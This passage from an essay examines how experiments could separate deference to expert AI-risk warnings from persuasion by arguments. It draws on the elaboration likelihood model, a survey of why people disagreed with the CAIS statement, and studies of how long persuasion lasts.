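| Experts replace one's own reasons | 10% | 25% | 18% | 25% | −8 | −0.7 |
| Shared argument, imperfect reader | 10% | 25% | 18% | 29% | −4 | −0.5 |
| Separate evidence, weighed together | 10% | 25% | 18% | 40% | +7 | 0 |
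| Experts license the argument | 10% | 25% | 12% | 40% | +13 | +0.5 |

Yudkowsky's equation and Zagzebski's strict deference both predict a negative interaction, although they give opposite advice. Researchers would have to tell them apart by which influence disappears. The cue has no effect on people who have read the argument if the argument screens off the experts, as Yudkowsky holds, whereas the argument has no effect on people who have seen the cue if the experts replace people's own reasons, as Zagzebski holds. Hardwig's view also leads to the second prediction, at least where the experts agree. Lackey's view is compatible with either row where people weigh both the experts and the argument, depending on how much the experts' reasons overlap with the argument. Alexander's caution leads to the last row.

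The row for separate evidence shows a problem with measuring the interaction in percentage points. The two influences are independent, yet together they add seven points more than the sum of their separate effects, because tripling the odds adds more points at 18% than at 10%. For someone who starts at 50%, the same evidence gives 75% and 67% separately and 86% together, so the interaction is −6 points.

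Researchers can avoid this by converting answers to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. But the log-odds of zero are undefined, and some people put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. Researchers would have to decide in advance what to do with those answers.

The size of the measured interaction also depends on which question people are asked. Suppose someone thinks extinction has a 10% chance if the risk is serious and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. When her confidence that the risk is serious rises from 10% to 40%, her stated probability of extinction rises only from about 1% to 4%. Every interaction in percentage points is therefore about a tenth as large when measured by the extinction question. An experiment that measures the interaction in points should also ask people how confident they are that the risk is serious. If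 it asked only about extinction, it would need far more participants to detect any difference between these views.

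## What do the sizes of the two effects reveal about deference?

Suppose researchers ran the four-group experiment with 20,000 people and found that the expert cue raised the average estimate of extinction risk by three points and the argument raised it by four. They would know how much each text changed the average but not how any participant had reasoned.

A woman who reads that Geoffrey Hinton fears extinction may raise her estimate of the risk because she trusts his judgement, which is deference. But the warning may only draw her attention to the subject, and she may then work out for herself why a very capable machine could be dangerous. Or the word "extinction" may frighten her into giving a higher number. If attention or fear explains the change, a warning from a famous actor might have worked just as well.

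The effect of an argument is just as ambiguous. People may accept an argument because it is sound, because it is vivid, or because its author seems to know the subject. People who accept it for the last reason are still deferring, even if the author is unnamed.

If arguments have no clear effect, as with Clearer Thinking's explanations, people may be ignoring reasons, may have heard these ones before, or may find them convincing but distrust their own judgement, which can be sensible. A new argument might persuade people who already knew the old ones, and an expert endorsement might persuade people who distrust their own judgement.

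### Two populations with the same averages

Even if cues worked only through deference and arguments only through reasoning, the average effects wouldn't show how many people defer. The same averages could come from a population in which everybody responds a little to both, or from one in which half the people respond only to cues and the other half only to arguments.

| | Cue | Argument | Both |
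|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform population** | Everyone +2 | Everyone +2 | Everyone +4 |
| **Split population** | Half +4, half 0 | Half +4, half 0 | Everyone +4 |
| **Average in either** | +2 | +2 | +4 |

The uniform and split populations both have b1 and b2 equal to 2 and b3 equal to 0 in the formula for the four-group experiment, even though everyone in the uniform population defers slightly, while half of the split population follows experts and ignores reasons. A population would also give these averages if each influence moved the same half of the people by four points and the other half not at all.

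The spread of answers differs between the populations in principle, because a cue moves only some people in the split population. But if the standard deviation starts at 25 points, and how far people move is unrelated to their starting estimates, the cue raises it only to 25.08. Detecting that increase would take more than 700,000 people per group.

A more practical method is to test each person many times, with cues and arguments on a range of topics. In the split population, the people who respond to cues would be the ones who don't respond to arguments. The method works only if people who defer to experts about AI also defer about other topics, such as vaccines, and they may not. Researchers can also vary a circumstance that makes people rely more on experts or more on arguments. The best-known experiment of this kind varied how much the subject mattered to the listener.

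### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the chancellor was collecting proposals for changing the university. Each student then heard a recording of the same man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The researchers varied three things:

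- **Personal stake.** Half the students learned that the changes would start the following year, and half that they would start in ten years, long after they had left.
- **Source expertise.** Students heard that the proposal came either from a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.
- **Argument strength.** The strong version used statistics, such as evidence that the exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak version used opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who took the exam and now had a prestigious job. Both had eight arguments and were equally long.

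The table gives the students' average agreement, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam would start the next year, strong arguments produced about 1.1 points more agreement than weak ones, while the expert source added only about 0.1. When it was ten years away, argument strength made a difference of about 0.3 points and the source about 0.7. Averaged across the two dates, the effects are 0.7 for arguments and 0.4 for the source, which describe neither group of students well.

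The experiment had only about 18 students for each combination, and the evidence that the stake changed the effect of expertise was barely statistically significant. Part of the effect of expertise also came from the high school class lowering agreement rather than the commission raising it. Among students who had nothing at stake, those who heard the commission's proposal didn't agree with it significantly more than those who heard no recording.

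Students also rated how qualified the speaker was, from 1 to 11. The expert label raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. So a good argument can make a speaker seem more qualified than an expert label does. Some people who seem to have followed the argument for AI risk may therefore be trusting the speaker because the argument made the speaker sound like an expert.

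### Two routes to persuasion, or one?

Petty and Cacioppo explain results like these with the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the reasons in a message. People who are motivated and able to think carefully judge the arguments (the "central route"), while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise (the "peripheral route"). Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

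A cue can also affect how much people think. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes an experiment in which people read arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive source. This made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. Hinton's name could likewise get people to read an argument they would otherwise have skipped. If the argument was good, b3 would be positive even though nobody had deferred to him.

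The evidence for the model is mixed. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined earlier experiments and found that a personal stake made strong arguments about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive by a similar amount. But this pattern came almost entirely from experiments by Petty, Cacioppo and researchers close to them. The average effects in other laboratories were close to zero, and Johnson and Eagly couldn't find out why the results differed.

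Large replications have tested a related prediction, that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking. In one with 2,365 participants, listed in FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, but the difference wasn't detectably larger among people who enjoy thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) used an improved procedure with 1,219 people at nine sites and did find the predicted pattern, though it was much weaker than in the original study.

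The most discouraging replication is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated a 1983 version of the experiment that used razor advertisements, with celebrities in place of experts. They reproduced only three of 27 findings. But only 36% of their American and Australian students recognised the celebrities, compared with 94% in the original, and these students didn't find the "strong" arguments more persuasive than the weak ones. The experiment therefore couldn't show when people respond to fame and when they respond to good arguments.

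Kruglanski and Thompson object to the theory itself, arguing that sources and arguments are both evidence and that people weigh them by a single process. In the usual experiments, the arguments are longer and more complicated than the cues, so they take more effort to use. People with little at stake may therefore skip anything long, rather than arguments in particular. This is another reason to match an expert cue and an argument for length.

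*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* also favours a single process. Participants judged how strongly a fictional character should believe a claim, and both the source's reliability and the argument's quality affected their judgments, whether or not the character was thinking hard. But participants may have described how a sensible person would respond, and distracted people may respond differently.

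Another criticism, from *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, is that the classic experiments on "strong" arguments mixed up how well an argument supports its conclusion with how good or bad the outcomes it describes are. A text about extinction from AI could be more persuasive than one about AI hiring software because extinction is worse, even if the first text's reasoning is no better.

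### Does extinction feel like a personal stake?

Many people may see extinction as a low personal stake, even though it would include their own death and so ought to be the highest possible one. They think of it as much more than ten years away, and Petty and colleagues created a low stake just by moving an exam ten years into the future.

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. In 21.6% of those comments, people wrote that AI wasn't a threat yet. One pointed out that Siri couldn't even take down their text messages reliably. Many seemed to think that if AI couldn't cause extinction now, nobody needed to worry about it now.

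People who feel this way are closer to the students with the distant exam, so under the model they should rely more on who gives a warning than on the reasons for it. The warnings of September 2026 may have changed that. Evan Hubinger spoke of a danger within a decade, and Paul Christiano of one within three years. If these dates make the danger feel personal, people should become more sensitive to the quality of the argument. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same argument but varying how soon the danger might arise.

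High stakes give people a reason to think, but not the knowledge to judge a claim about how AI systems learn. Someone who is terrified of AI and can't follow the technical argument may depend on experts more than someone who is mildly curious.

Extinction may also matter to people because it involves their values, such as a religious belief about how the world will end. Johnson and Eagly found that people whose values were involved were about half a standard deviation harder to persuade. Strong arguments reduced this resistance but didn't remove it. So "high stake" could mean that people listen more carefully, or that they have already made up their minds.

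### The reasons people give

The simplest way to find out whether people defer is to ask them why they hold their view. These were the main reasons in the comments that Rethink Priorities sorted (a comment could contain several):

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
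| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Most of the objections are to the statement itself, and none of the categories is about the signatories. The most common objection may be a reaction to the statement's wording, since many people objected to putting AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Hardly anyone whom Rethink Priorities quotes questions the experts' knowledge or motives, though one person guessed that "these people" had watched too many science fiction films.

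Authority could still matter. The sentence these people judged names no experts. Rethink Priorities also sorted only the comments of people who disagreed, and anyone who deferred to the signatories would have agreed. Many of those who agreed wrote little more than that AI was risky, which could reflect deference or just a wish to finish the survey.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason afterwards. Somebody who dislikes being told what to worry about might write that climate change is more urgent, and even an excellent argument that AI is urgent too wouldn't change their mind.

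### Better tests of deference

Researchers can learn more from what changes people's minds than from the reasons people give. One way to test for deference is to compare how people respond to a strong argument and to a version that lacks an essential step. A person who defers should respond about equally to both if the same expert presents them.

This test can mislead, though, because an argument can work as a cue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change Britons' minds about policy in text conversations. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the types of persuader. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The researchers suggest that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a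 strong case. If so, a list of ten reasons to fear AI might be more persuasive than a list of three even if nobody thought about the reasons. Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone eight arguments.

The result for inaccurate claims shows that people accepted statements they couldn't check. Anyone who does that is relying on the speaker, even if they then reason carefully about what they were told. The result doesn't show that people can't reason, because a false statistic would often be a good reason if it were true.

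Asking people to recall the reasons is probably a poor test of whether those reasons persuaded them. In the exam experiment, the number of arguments students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed, with a correlation of 0.05 for strong arguments and −0.09 for weak ones. People can remember an argument because it annoyed them, or be convinced by one and forget the details. It may be more useful to ask which facts, if they turned out to be false, would change their minds.

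The most direct test of deference is to take away the expert's support and the argument separately. Researchers could show people an expert's warning and the argument for it, then tell some that the expert has changed their mind, give others a good refutation of the argument, and see which lowers concern more. The two overlap, because an expert who abandons an argument has probably found something wrong with it. Researchers also can't honestly say that Hinton has recanted, so they would need an expert who really has, or an invented one, in which case they would tell participants afterwards.

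The average response to a retraction wouldn't distinguish the uniform population from the split one either. If the retraction fully undid the cue's effect, the average would fall by two points in both. Researchers would have to follow individuals and see whether the people whose estimates rose most after the warning fell most after the retraction. They would also need a comparison group that got no retraction, because people who give unusually high answers tend to give lower ones when asked again.

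### How long persuasion lasts

The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that opinions last longer when people have thought about the reasons for them. If so, concern that came from an argument should outlast concern that came from a famous name. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a better idea of how quickly persuasion fades, but most of it is about politics and conversations with AI.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When people in the 2026 experiments answered again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

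That comparison is relevant to the model because the AI wrote long replies almost instantly, giving people less time to think of objections. If shallow thinking makes persuasion fade, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is weak evidence against the model, because the estimates are so uncertain that anything from almost none to about a quarter of either effect could have remained.

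*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a pattern closer to what the model predicts. At first, talking to an AI tutor corrected people's false beliefs better than reading a textbook passage did, but much of that advantage was gone two months later. The conversation may have made the corrections easy to accept without making people think harder. Alternatively, the effect of any single lesson may fade, and the larger effect may have had more room to shrink.

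The effects of shorter messages can fade within days or weeks. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. In two experiments with 6,983 people, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, the effects of fact-checks had largely disappeared within two weeks. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result was only just significant.

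Whether people act on a new opinion may not be a good test of how carefully they thought about it. The model predicts that opinions based on careful thought guide behaviour better. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that telling the AI to use plenty of information made it better than other approaches at changing attitudes, but not at getting people to act. So someone persuaded by many facts about AI risk may be no more likely to sign a petition than someone persuaded another way.

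None of these experiments compared an expert's bare warning with an argument, so they can't show which has the longer-lasting effect. Testing this would require a very large sample. If a three-point effect shrinks to 40% of its size in a month, researchers have to detect a 1.2-point effect, which takes about six times as many people as detecting the original one. They would also have to allow for dropouts.

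Outside the laboratory, repeated messages make it harder to tell why concern persists. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a climate experiment with 2,588 people in which 32% of a single message's effect remained after a week, compared with 83% for three messages. The difference was gone after eight weeks. Warnings from famous AI scientists reappear in the news far more often than the full argument does. An American who is still worried months after reading about Hinton may have thought hard about the reasons, or may have recently seen his name in the news again.
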